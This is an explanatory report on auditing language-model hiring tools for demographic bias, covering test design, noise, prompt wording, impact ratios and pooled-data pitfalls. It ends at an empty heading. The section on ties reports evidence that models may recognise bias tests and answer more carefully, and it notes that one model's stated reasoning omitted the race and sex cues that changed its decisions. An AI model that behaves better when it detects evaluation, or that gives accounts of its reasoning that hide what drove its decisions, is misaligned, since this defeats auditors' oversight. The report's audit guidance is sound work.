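GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap on either trait, and on these figures it would meet the invented employer's 1-point limit. Its answers still differed within 1,775 of the Black–White pairs (7.4%), a higher share than for GPT-3.5-turbo. The gap was small because these disagreements split almost evenly, with 871 favouring the White name and 904 the Black name. An individual applicant could therefore still lose an interview when the name changed.

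Some of those disagreements may have nothing to do with names. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero so that the models would answer consistently, but Keita and colleagues warn that this setting does not guarantee identical outputs. An auditor can measure the noise by submitting each application twice under the same name. If about 7% of those pairs also disagree, the names probably did not cause the original disagreements.

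A similar instability can affect the written report. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) studied nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. Changing the applicant's name left their facts largely stable but shifted the evaluative language, mostly in extreme cases. They argue that standard fairness audits might miss this because the effects go in both directions. The invented employer's auditor should therefore compare the praise and criticism in paired suitability reports as well as the scores.

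These results apply to the models and settings that the researchers tested. Gao and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning, and a tool that leaves it on could behave differently. Models of similar age can also differ greatly. Roy and colleagues compared names associated with five US racial and ethnic groups and found 29 significant differences between groups, all in one model, Nemotron-3-Ultra. It gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names.

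### How earlier studies compare

Earlier experiments found bias in both directions. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which match résumés to jobs by comparing vectors. They selected the closest 10% of résumés for each job and checked whether some groups appeared more often than others. White names appeared more often in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names appeared more often in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. These figures measure how often a group had an advantage, not how large it was, so they aren't comparable with a gap of 2.12 points. They also concern a different stage of the process, so an employer whose tool filters applicants by similarity before a chat model scores them needs to test both stages.

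Gaebler and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. They then had eight models rate each version from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and minority applicants moderately higher than White ones. The pattern persisted when the researchers told GPT-3.5 to follow official anti-discrimination guidelines, and when they replaced the district's name with that of a mostly White district in West Virginia.

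An and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100, and summarise the work in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher than White men, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. These differences are tiny, but they can affect who advances because many applicants score near any cutoff. With a cutoff of 80, An and colleagues estimate that Black men's chance of advancing would fall by 1.4 percentage points and Black women's would rise by 1.7.

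Their results also show why an audit should test race and sex together. Averaged over both sexes, the Black applicants scored only about 0.07 points below the White ones. An auditor who looked at race alone would find almost no difference, because the advantage for Black women largely offsets the penalty for Black men.

All three chat-model studies tested a version of GPT-3.5, but Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men, while An and colleagues and Gaebler and colleagues found that it favoured women. Gao and colleagues asked for yes-or-no answers about entry-level jobs, whereas the other two studies asked for numerical ratings. The reversal that Gao and colleagues report is therefore real within their experiment, but it comes from a single pre-2024 model whose bias depends on the task. Gaebler and colleagues also tested Claude 2, another 2023 model, and found no general preference for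 White men.

### Possible causes

Researchers have proposed two main causes. Models first learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and may pick up associations that influence human employers. Developers then fine-tune the models using people's feedback and procedures meant to reduce bias, and this may overcorrect. An and colleagues suggest both causes. A Knowledge at Wharton summary of later work by Gaebler's group on 11 models also raises overcorrection as a possibility. Gao and colleagues think this account fits the sequence of OpenAI models, which favoured White names in 2023, Black names in 2024 and neither in 2026.

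The sequence is suggestive, but developers change the training data, model size and fine-tuning between releases, and Gao and colleagues did not separate their effects. Meta's two Llama models came out four months apart, yet the smaller one has a 3-point gap and the larger one almost none. A more direct test would be to run the same pairs through one model before and after fine-tuning.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that interview rates differed by up to 12% by race or sex once the prompts included realistic details, such as the company's name and culture. When the researchers neutralised patterns in the models' internal calculations that corresponded to race and sex, the differences usually fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%. This suggests that the models' internal representation of race and sex contributes to the gap, but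 it doesn't show which stage of training made that representation affect hiring decisions. The fix requires access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a commercial model normally doesn't have.

### Cues other than names

An auditor can use the same method for anything that should not affect the score, as long as it can be changed without changing the applicant's qualifications.

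Keita and colleagues made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, and in descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. All five models estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. To separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the name, title and pronouns, the researchers tested every combination of the two on 300 résumés, using four of the models in two recruiter roles each. Male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, and a male name, title and pronouns raised it in four.

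One of the models, GPT-4o-mini, favoured women by 1.85 points in Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no test but estimated salaries $899 higher for the male versions of the applications. A tool that passes a bias test on shortlisting may therefore still be biased when it suggests pay.

Keita and colleagues cite a review of hiring experiments, which found that human employers discriminate against older and disabled applicants at least as severely as they discriminate by ethnicity. Age bias in language models has been studied less. Gao and colleagues and Keita and colleagues both held age constant, and Wen and colleagues leave it to future research. Age is also harder to isolate than a name. If the auditor changes a payroll applicant's graduation year from 2012 to 1988 but lists the same ten years of work, the older applicant has a long unexplained gap, and filling that gap with jobs gives the older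 applicant more experience. It makes sense to test both versions and check whether the older applicant loses points in each.

**Disability.** Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, gave models candidates who were matched except for their answers to a question about disability. The models consistently favoured candidates who said they had no disability, and were less likely to choose even those who declined to answer. Employers often collect this information to monitor diversity, so they can simply withhold the answers from the model. This doesn't help applicants whose résumés mention a disability elsewhere, such as in an award or a volunteer role.

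Roy and colleagues found that the caste-associated surnames they tested had no significant overall effect on scores. But when the same models were asked to invent names for people in various jobs, only 8% to 11% of the names had surnames from the protected castes and tribes, which make up about 29% of India's population. A model can therefore show a stereotype in what it writes without showing it in its scores. Roy and colleagues report that *Invisible Filters* (2025), which tested names signalling caste, region and gender in Indian interview transcripts, detected no significant effect, but they also cite a study in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often.

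**AI-written résumés.** Applicants increasingly use language models to write their résumés, and a scoring tool may favor text in its own style. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such models were common and had several models rewrite them. Most models favored their own versions over the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for content quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. Accounting was among the fields with the largest effects.

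Xu and colleagues reduced this preference by 17% to 63% with two measures: instructing the model to ignore where a résumé came from, and combining its vote with those of smaller models. Use of a particular chatbot is not a protected trait, so an audit limited to race and sex would miss the problem.

### What removing names can and cannot fix

The invented employer could fix this by replacing the name with an applicant number before the model scores the application. Changing the name could then no longer change the score. The software has to remove the name everywhere, including from the email address and the file name. The auditor can check this by running the matched pairs through the whole system again. Any difference beyond the usual noise means that the name is still reaching the model.

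Even without a name, a résumé can reveal an applicant's ethnicity and sex. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore, varying only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models identified ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages, and worked out sex mainly from activities and hobbies. Chinese men generally did best, and Malay women most often ranked last when the models scored applicants individually. Some of these details may be relevant to a job, as a robotics club could be for an engineer. But the Chinese-associated version still won most often in a smaller test of four models, where only the stated language differed and no job required it.

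Deleting the languages an applicant lists would not be enough to hide their background. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) listed English for every applicant and varied only the text about community work, activities and interests. Nine models still identified the intended background about 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the clues were explicit, and their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% when the clues were faint.

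However, a model that can infer an applicant's background doesn't necessarily use it. In Chen and Xiao's test, the common effect on scores was less than 0.13 points out of 100, and most models shortlisted everyone. Tan and colleagues found larger differences, but they counted how often each group got the top score for a job, which a single point can decide. Chen and Xiao also tried this measure, but their results were too imprecise to confirm or rule out such differences.

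Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and sex from the real applications for teaching jobs, and the differences in selection rates between groups hardly changed. The models could still often infer race and sex from what remained. Some of the differences in selection rates may also have reflected differences in qualifications, which removing those signs would not affect.

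Removing every detail that hints at an applicant's group is unrealistic. Wilson and Caliskan argue that such details are often inseparable from achievements that matter for the job. For example, if a payroll applicant kept the accounts for a mosque, deleting that line to hide the applicant's religion would also delete evidence of relevant experience.

Hiding names takes little effort and is worth doing where a model reacts to them. But a tool that never receives names will show no gap in a name test, even if it deducts points for a women's college or a career break. The auditor should instead test such a tool with pairs that differ in the details it still receives, and also compare the selection rates of real applicants.

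## How the design of a bias test changes its result

Two competent audits can reach opposite conclusions about similar models, or even the same one. In a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, Rozado (2026) describes an experiment in which models comparing a man's résumé with a woman's more often chose the woman. When given one résumé at a time, the models rated men and women about equally. Audits usually differ in models, résumés, prompts and output formats all at once, so comparing their results can't show which difference matters.

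### A reversal in charitable aid

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) kept the materials constant and varied the format. Fourteen models judged 600 invented requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, under names that signalled race and sex. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, and Asian claimants also scored slightly higher than White claimants. But when the models ranked several requests side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions lower than White claimants.

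Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among the claimants. When the requests differed only in the claimant's name, nearly every model gave everyone the same amount. Lukk then disguised the test by giving each claimant a different story and rotating the names across stories. The average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that models may recognise an obvious bias test and answer more carefully. Some of the increase may be noise. Different stories attract different amounts, and Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so random gaps don't cancel out.

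### Looking for the same reversal in hiring

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each field, they took twelve invented, nameless profiles published with *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) and paired each with 40 names. The models gave a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four applicants with ties allowed.

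The researchers planned 36 comparisons, which set Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against White applicants, and women against men, in every field and format. None of the 36 gaps was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. They also did not find the reversal. In hiring, the difference between the rating gap and the ranking gap for Black applicants was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17.

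These are the hiring results for Black and White applicants. Positive figures favour Black names, the reverse of the fourteen-model table. The ranking figure includes sets of applications that the researchers added later.

| Output format | Black minus White | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
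| Ranking of four | +0.008 positions | −0.044 to +0.060 |

The rating gap deserves attention even though it is not statistically significant. It is about half the size of Lukk's and in the same direction, and four of the five models show it. The gap of 0.047 is about 1.2% of the distance from 1 to 5, which would be 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale, more than the invented employer's limit of 1 point. This conversion is rough because models use the two scales differently, but a gap that isn't significant can still be too big for an employer to accept.

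### How small a gap the test could find

A test that finds no bias is informative only if it could have detected bias that was present. Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether their test could by adding gaps of known size to the triage rankings and running their usual analysis.

| Planted gap, in positions | Gap the analysis found | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
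| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably found the two larger gaps. It could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero, and the gap in dispute, Lukk's 0.067 positions, lies between them.

The researchers therefore also ran equivalence tests. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data are compatible with no gap, while an equivalence test checks whether they are compatible with a gap of a stated size, here the gaps that Lukk published. The invented employer applies the same kind of test by requiring the whole confidence interval to lie within 1 point of zero.

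For hiring, the first 150 disguised sets of four applications were too few for a conclusive result. The researchers disclose that they added 600 more after seeing that result. With all 750 sets, they could rule out a ranking penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 positions, which excludes one as large as Lukk's 0.067. They could also rule out a rating gap of more than 0.084 points, just under Lukk's 0.09. In lending and triage, the smallest ranking gaps they had a good chance of detecting were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so they could have missed a penalty of Lukk's size there. They also let models declare ties, whereas earlier side-by-side audits required a strict order, so an employer whose tool forces a strict ranking can't rely on this result.

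*Minimal But Conditional* (2026), a preprint on three models, first confirmed that the models could tell stronger candidates from weaker ones. Without that check, a model that ignored the résumés and gave everyone the same score would look fair. The audit then tried to provoke bias with weaker candidates, a more relaxed prompt and language about cultural fit, but bias by race and gender stayed very small throughout.

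An auditor needs both the quality check, which shows that the model reads the résumés, and the planted gap, which shows that the analysis can detect a bias of a given size.

Noise can also make a fair tool look biased. Suppose the invented employer's tool gives the same application scores that differ by 2 points, on average, from one run to the next. An auditor scores the application under names from six groups and subtracts the lowest score from the highest. Even if names have no effect, this gap will average about 4.5 points, because the highest and lowest of six random scores are usually further apart than two random scores. Morla and colleagues calculate that comparing the six-name gap with the difference between two runs inflates the apparent bias by a factor of about 2.25. They made this mistake in an earlier draft, where they treated a ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity.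 A fair test compares the six-name gap with the gap between the highest and lowest scores from six runs under the same name.

### Why a tie is uninformative

Vohra and Ravikiran built four kinds of sets for the ranking task. In a separate session, they showed each model a request it had received and asked what the request was for. The model first answered from a list of possible answers and later in its own words.

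| The four applications in a set | Sets in which all four tied | Called a fairness test, from a list | Called a fairness test, in own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same profile, names from four racial groups | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same profile, names from one group, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different profiles, names from four racial groups | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different profiles, names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

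The ties in the first row are weak evidence of fairness, because models also tied every set in the second row, where only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. They were allowed to declare ties and were comparing four applicants with the same qualifications, so a tie was the obvious answer. These ties don't show how a model would rank two applicants of slightly different quality, where a preference for one group could decide the order. The researchers therefore took all their ranking results from the disguised sets in the third row.

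The ties also aren't evidence that models hide a bias when they recognise a test. Recognition and identical content always occurred together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The last two columns show how much measured recognition depends on the question. The sets in the bottom row contained no racial comparison, yet models selected "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of options for 74% of them. When the question was open-ended, the models' answers described such a test for only 5%. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) reports a similar problem in a general benchmark for test recognition, where a question that works well on one model can do little better than chance on another.

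Some evidence suggests that models answer differently when they recognise a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied the influence of models' own values rather than hiring. When it added a note to each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation, measured bias fell greatly. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for such changes. Bias tests may resemble examples from the model's training, and the model may repeat the careful answers it learned there without recognising a test. Either way, an auditor who uses an obvious test risks measuring unusually good behaviour.

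### Order effects and accidental differences

Applicants whom Vohra and Ravikiran listed first gained 0.11 positions on average, or about one place in every nine sets. This gain was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic gap in the rankings. The paper's title overstates this result. The order effect may be larger than any demographic effect, but the interval for the difference between it and the largest demographic gap includes zero.

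The direction of the order effect also varies. Roy and colleagues found that their four models favoured résumés shown later. Order can also cause group bias. If a recruiter pastes in applicants alphabetically, surnames early in the alphabet always come first, and these surnames are more common in some ethnic groups than in others.

Mistakes in the test materials can produce a false result too. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their rating instructions, one version appeared to lower the scores of Black-named applicants by 0.32 points. But their schedule had accidentally given those names weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the White-named ones. Once they compared the same applications, the effect of the wording fell to −0.01. *Minimal But Conditional* reports a similar case, in which an apparent preference for more experienced candidates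 came mostly from how the researchers had built the résumés.

### Does this contradict the fourteen-model study?

Gao and colleagues found that nine of thirteen newer models favoured Black names in yes-or-no decisions, by 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points. These results seem to conflict with those of Vohra and Ravikiran, who found a gap of 0.2 points against Black names, with an interval that allows for an advantage of at most 0.2 points in their favour.

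The sample sizes explain much of this. In the hiring test, each of the five models made 120 yes-or-no decisions under Black names and 120 under White names, or 600 for each group. One decision in 600 is 0.17 percentage points, so the whole gap is about one decision. The narrow interval suggests that names almost never changed a decision, probably because most of the twelve profiles were too clearly strong or weak for a name to matter.

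The fourteen-model study had 24,024 pairs for each model, so it could include many more borderline cases. Qwen3.5-397B, the only model in both studies, changed its answer when the name changed in 5.6% of those pairs and favoured Black names by 1.04 percentage points. In the smaller study, a gap of that size would be about one answer out of 120.

The two studies don't conflict. They tested mostly different models on very different applications, and the smaller study could easily have missed the gap in the one model they share. The fourteen-model study is the better evidence on yes-or-no screening, but it didn't test rankings, so Vohra and Ravikiran's work is more useful to an auditor there.

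### Company details and the wording of the prompt

In their prompt, Vohra and Ravikiran presented an application and asked whether to shortlist it, without naming a job or an employer. Real prompts contain far more text, which can change the result.

Karvonen and Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first tested four open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with a simple prompt that told them not to discriminate. The gap between Black and White applicants was about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture to the prompt. With details from Meta's careers page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants, even though the prompt still told the model not to discriminate.

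The same details produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash when the models answered only yes or no. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first removed the gap, and telling the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Karvonen and Marks used an older Claude model for that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone, and the gap can't be large when almost no one is accepted.

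All these gaps favoured Black and female applicants. They remained when the researchers deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's text, so those phrases do not fully explain them. A recruiter could not have spotted the bias by reading the models' explanations. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

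The models tested were from 2024 and 2025, and the prompts lacked detailed job descriptions. *Minimal But Conditional* also added culture-fit language, but it tested newer models and found little bias. An auditor can't predict from either result how a particular employer's text will affect a particular tool.

Even a small change to the instruction can change the result if it changes what information the model uses. Keita and colleagues gave models the same full résumés but asked for a salary estimate based either on the entire profile or "on the name only". The name-only instruction widened the gap between men and women in eight of ten combinations of model and recruiter role. For DeepSeek in the role of an ordinary recruiter, the gap rose from $1,924 to $3,486. In Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment, the rewordings that had no effect kept the task the same.

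The wording of the job advertisement can also change the result. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small open-weight models score from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Some adverts used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and others used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Women averaged 6.72 with the competitive adverts and 7.53 with the cooperative ones, while men averaged 6.85 and 7.11. An auditor testing these models with only the competitive adverts would find women 0.13 points behind men, but with only the cooperative adverts would find them 0.42 points ahead.

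For race, the researchers compared inclusive adverts with ones that asked for things like "seamless cultural fit". The culture-fit wording lowered Black candidates' average score by 2.20 points, from 8.45 to 6.25, and White candidates' by 1.00, from 7.16 to 6.16. The larger fall cut Black candidates' average lead from 1.29 points to 0.09 but did not put them behind White candidates. The exception was Mistral, which scored candidates from the other groups 1.27 points lower than White candidates.

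These effects are probably much larger than a résumé-screening tool would show. The prompt stated each candidate's sex or race and gave no work history, so the models had little other information to use. The models were also recommending jobs rather than screening applicants. Still, the experiment gives the invented employer good reason to run its audit with the actual payroll advert and to repeat the test if someone rewrites the advert.

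### A procedure for auditors

The invented employer's auditor can guard against these problems in five steps.

1. Test the deployed format. Use the real advert, the full prompt, the 0–100 score and the cutoff of 70, with the model's reasoning switched on or off as it is in daily use. If the employer later asks for rankings instead, test those separately.
2. Vary the order. The tool scores each applicant in a separate request, so order matters only if recruiters also ask it to compare finalists. In that case, show each pair both ways round, and in larger sets give every group each position equally often.
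3. Plant a known bias. In a test copy of the tool, take 1 point off the score whenever the name belongs to one chosen group, and don't tell the person who analyses the results. If the analysis misses it, the sample is too small or someone has mixed up the groups.
4. State the smallest detectable gap beside the result. For the invented employer's 4,550 pairs, that is a difference of about 1 percentage point in the shares reaching 70.
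5. Disguise the test. Send the two versions of an application in separate requests, mixed in with ordinary applications, and don't mention an audit. Check that each group's names appear equally often on strong and weak résumés.

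## Comparing selection rates among real applicants

A matched-application test shows what a tool does when two applications differ only in a name. Real applications also differ in colleges, career breaks and layouts that may confuse the parser, and any of these could put one group at a disadvantage. To measure the combined effect, the auditor uses live records to compare how often the tool passed applicants from each group.

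The two methods can give opposite answers about the same tool. For example, a rule about career gaps can lower women's selection rate without changing the result of a name test. A tool can also mark women down for their names but still select men and women at equal rates, if the women who apply are better qualified than the men.

### Calculating the impact ratio

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool passes to the next stage. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate. Suppose the invented employer's 4,000 applicants belong to two groups.

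| Group | Applicants | Shortlisted | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,400 | 720 | 30% | 1.00 |
| B | 1,600 | 352 | 22% | 0.73 |

At group A's rate, 480 people from group B would have made the shortlist, 128 more than did.

Some of this difference could be luck. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use a standard check, the two-sample z-test. Let *s* be a group's selection rate, *n* its number of applicants, and *p* the selection rate of both groups together. Then:

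z = (s_A − s_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here *p* is 1,072 / 4,000, or 0.268, and the denominator of the *z* formula is 0.0143. Dividing 0.08 by 0.0143 gives a *z* of about 5.6, above the usual significance threshold of 1.96, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

The existence of the disparity is more certain than its size. The 95% confidence interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.66 to 0.82, so the underlying ratio could be slightly above 0.8. But the 0.8 threshold is a rule of thumb, and an employer with a ratio of 0.81 has much the same problem as one with 0.79.

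The four-fifths rule's official status in the US is changing. It comes from guidelines that federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted in 1978. According to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, the commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the guidelines, but employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The National Law Review had reported that the EEOC's plan would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Auditors can use the ratio as a measure whatever its legal status.

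### New York's formula for scores

New York City bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023) sets out the calculations. For a tool that selects applicants or sorts them into categories, the auditor compares selection rates as above. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, then calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who scored above the median. Each group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by that of the highest-scoring group. The rule doesn't set a passing impact ratio for either type of tool.

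The median can be a poor substitute for the employer's real cutoff. Suppose the invented tool's median score is 58, and 1,224 people in group A (51%) and 776 in group B (48.5%) score above it. The ratio of these rates is 0.95, which is close to parity. But at the interview cutoff of 70, the ratio for the same applicants is 0.73, because a smaller share of group B has high scores. The auditor should therefore calculate the ratio at the cutoff in use, even where the law also requires the ratio at the median.

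### How the data can hide or create a disparity

**Small groups.** Suppose a smaller employer shortlists 12 of 40 applicants from one group and 11 of 50 from another. The rates are again 30% and 22%, with a ratio of 0.73, but z is only about 0.9, so chance could easily explain the gap. An auditor needs about 470 applicants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large.

In a small group, selecting one more person can change the impact ratio substantially. In a worked example in New York's rule, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do, though they must still publish its size and selection rate. This avoids false alarms, but a tool could treat a small group badly for years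 without a ratio to show it. Combining several years of records for the same job is better, provided the configured system has not changed.

**Intersecting groups.** New York requires separate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined. In another of its examples, with 168 applicants, women's ratio against men is 0.82, but Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, which an audit by sex alone would miss. However, there are only 12 Asian women in the example, 3 of whom score above the median. Two groups share the highest scoring rate, 75%, and one of them consists of just four men. If all four had scored above the median, the benchmark would have been 100%, and every other group's ratio would have fallen by a quarter. Splitting applicants into more groups also makes it more likely that the lowest ratio is low by chance. An auditor should calculate all the combinations, but report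 the numbers of people and a confidence interval with each ratio.

**Missing data.** Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose the invented employer asks about group membership after telling applicants the result. In group A, half of the applicants reply, whatever their result. In group B, half of the shortlisted applicants reply but only a third of the rejected ones. The records would show 360 of 1,200 people shortlisted in group A (30%) and 176 of 592 in group B (29.7%). The ratio would be 0.99, hiding the disparity. New York requires auditors to state how many people they left out because their category was unknown, but that number doesn't show whether shortlisted and rejected applicants replied at different rates. It helps to ask everyone when they apply, before they have a result, and to keep the answers away from the model and the recruiters.

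**Pooled jobs.** Suppose the invented employer also uses the tool to hire warehouse staff.

| Job | Group A shortlisted | Group B shortlisted | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll clerk | 720 of 2,400 (30%) | 352 of 1,600 (22%) | 0.73 |
| Warehouse staff | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 428 of 1,000 (42.8%) | 0.70 |
| Both together | 1,020 of 3,400 (30%) | 780 of 2,600 (30%) | 1.00 |

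Each job has a ratio well below 0.8, but the combined rates are equal. Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. For example, the tool might pass half of each group's applicants for one job and a tenth for another. If most of group A applies for the first job and most of group B for the second, group B's overall rate will be much lower than group A's.

New York's rule allows an audit to use data from several employers, and its worked example merges that data into a single set of tables. An employer that relies on a provider's published audit therefore learns little from a good ratio about how the tool treats its own applicants for a particular job, such as payroll clerk.

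### Four million applications to one provider

Bommasani and colleagues found that pooling hid disparities in real data. They obtained records from December 2018 to December 2022 from pymetrics, a hiring software provider. The records covered 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics could remove confidential information from the paper but could not veto the findings.

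Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. The tool scored their play; it was not a language model and did not read résumés. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted anything above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, 58% of a position's applicants received one. The researchers treated the rest as rejected, because an employer with thousands of applications is unlikely to look at those applicants again.

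With all positions pooled, no group's ratio fell below 0.8. The researchers then tested each position with at least 30 applicants who stated their race. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

| Measure | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled (White: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
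| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had passed at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Among real applicants, 31% of Black applicants and 19% of Asian applicants applied to positions with adverse impact. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary for the university's AI institute, instead gives 26% and 15%, which are the shares of applications.

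Testing hundreds of positions will produce some significant results by chance, so the researchers used a stricter significance threshold. Without it, the share of positions with adverse impact would have been 17.6% for Black applicants and 8.5% for Asian applicants. In office and administrative support, the category that would include payroll clerks, the pooled ratio for Black applicants was 0.83, but 3 of 41 positions still showed adverse impact under the stricter threshold.

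Race was missing for about 60% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low, because they could not count affected people who did not state their race and could not test positions where too few applicants did. They are right about the number of people, but the percentages could be too high or too low, since applicants who state their race may differ from those who don't.

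Employers can't use the percentages to predict how a language model would treat their applicants. But the effect of pooling is arithmetic, so it applies to any tool. The study also suggests that testing only before release is not enough. According to the paper, pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built, but the disparities still appeared.

### When the same system keeps rejecting the same person

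An applicant who fails at one employer has less reason to hope for success at the next if both use the same provider. Of the people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% failed at all four, and of those who applied to ten, 4% failed at all ten.

Some applicants will be rejected every time even if the decisions are independent. At the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% of applicants would be rejected four times in a row (0.418⁴), and about one in 6,000 would be rejected ten times in a row. Bommasani and colleagues made a more exact comparison using each position's rejection rate. They found more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce, regardless of how many positions people applied to.

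The system's design partly explains this. The company saved each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so a bad session could count against someone for most of a year. The researchers also found 42 models in use at more than one company, and an applicant would get the same score each time from the same model.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used the 83,000 fictitious applications that Kline, Rose and Walters had sent to large US companies. Repeated rejection in that data was about as common as it would be if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess of repeated rejections at pymetrics may come from relying on one provider.

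This comparison is weaker than it looks because real applicants differ in ability, so companies with no software in common would still often reject the same people. Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally attractive, which left no especially weak ones for every employer to reject. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, and they acknowledge that this limits their finding on repeated rejection.

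The researchers also ran a simulation, asking pymetrics to score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with 495 of its models. The 939 applicants for whom they got results each passed at least 52 models, so no one failed every model. But people don't apply for every kind of job. When the researchers limited each person to models that shared applicants with the models that had actually scored that person, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of failing them all below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

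*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics (2026)* discusses a reason to doubt that shared algorithms leave more people without work. If the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people who get one. An employer whose first choice takes another job hires the best remaining candidate, so an applicant rejected by one firm may still be hired by another. On this view, a shared system mostly changes who goes without a job, which is still serious for anyone the system keeps misjudging.

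An employer can't see any of this in its own records, so its auditor should ask the provider whether other employers use the same configured system and whether it stores scores for reuse.

### Eightfold's comparison with general models

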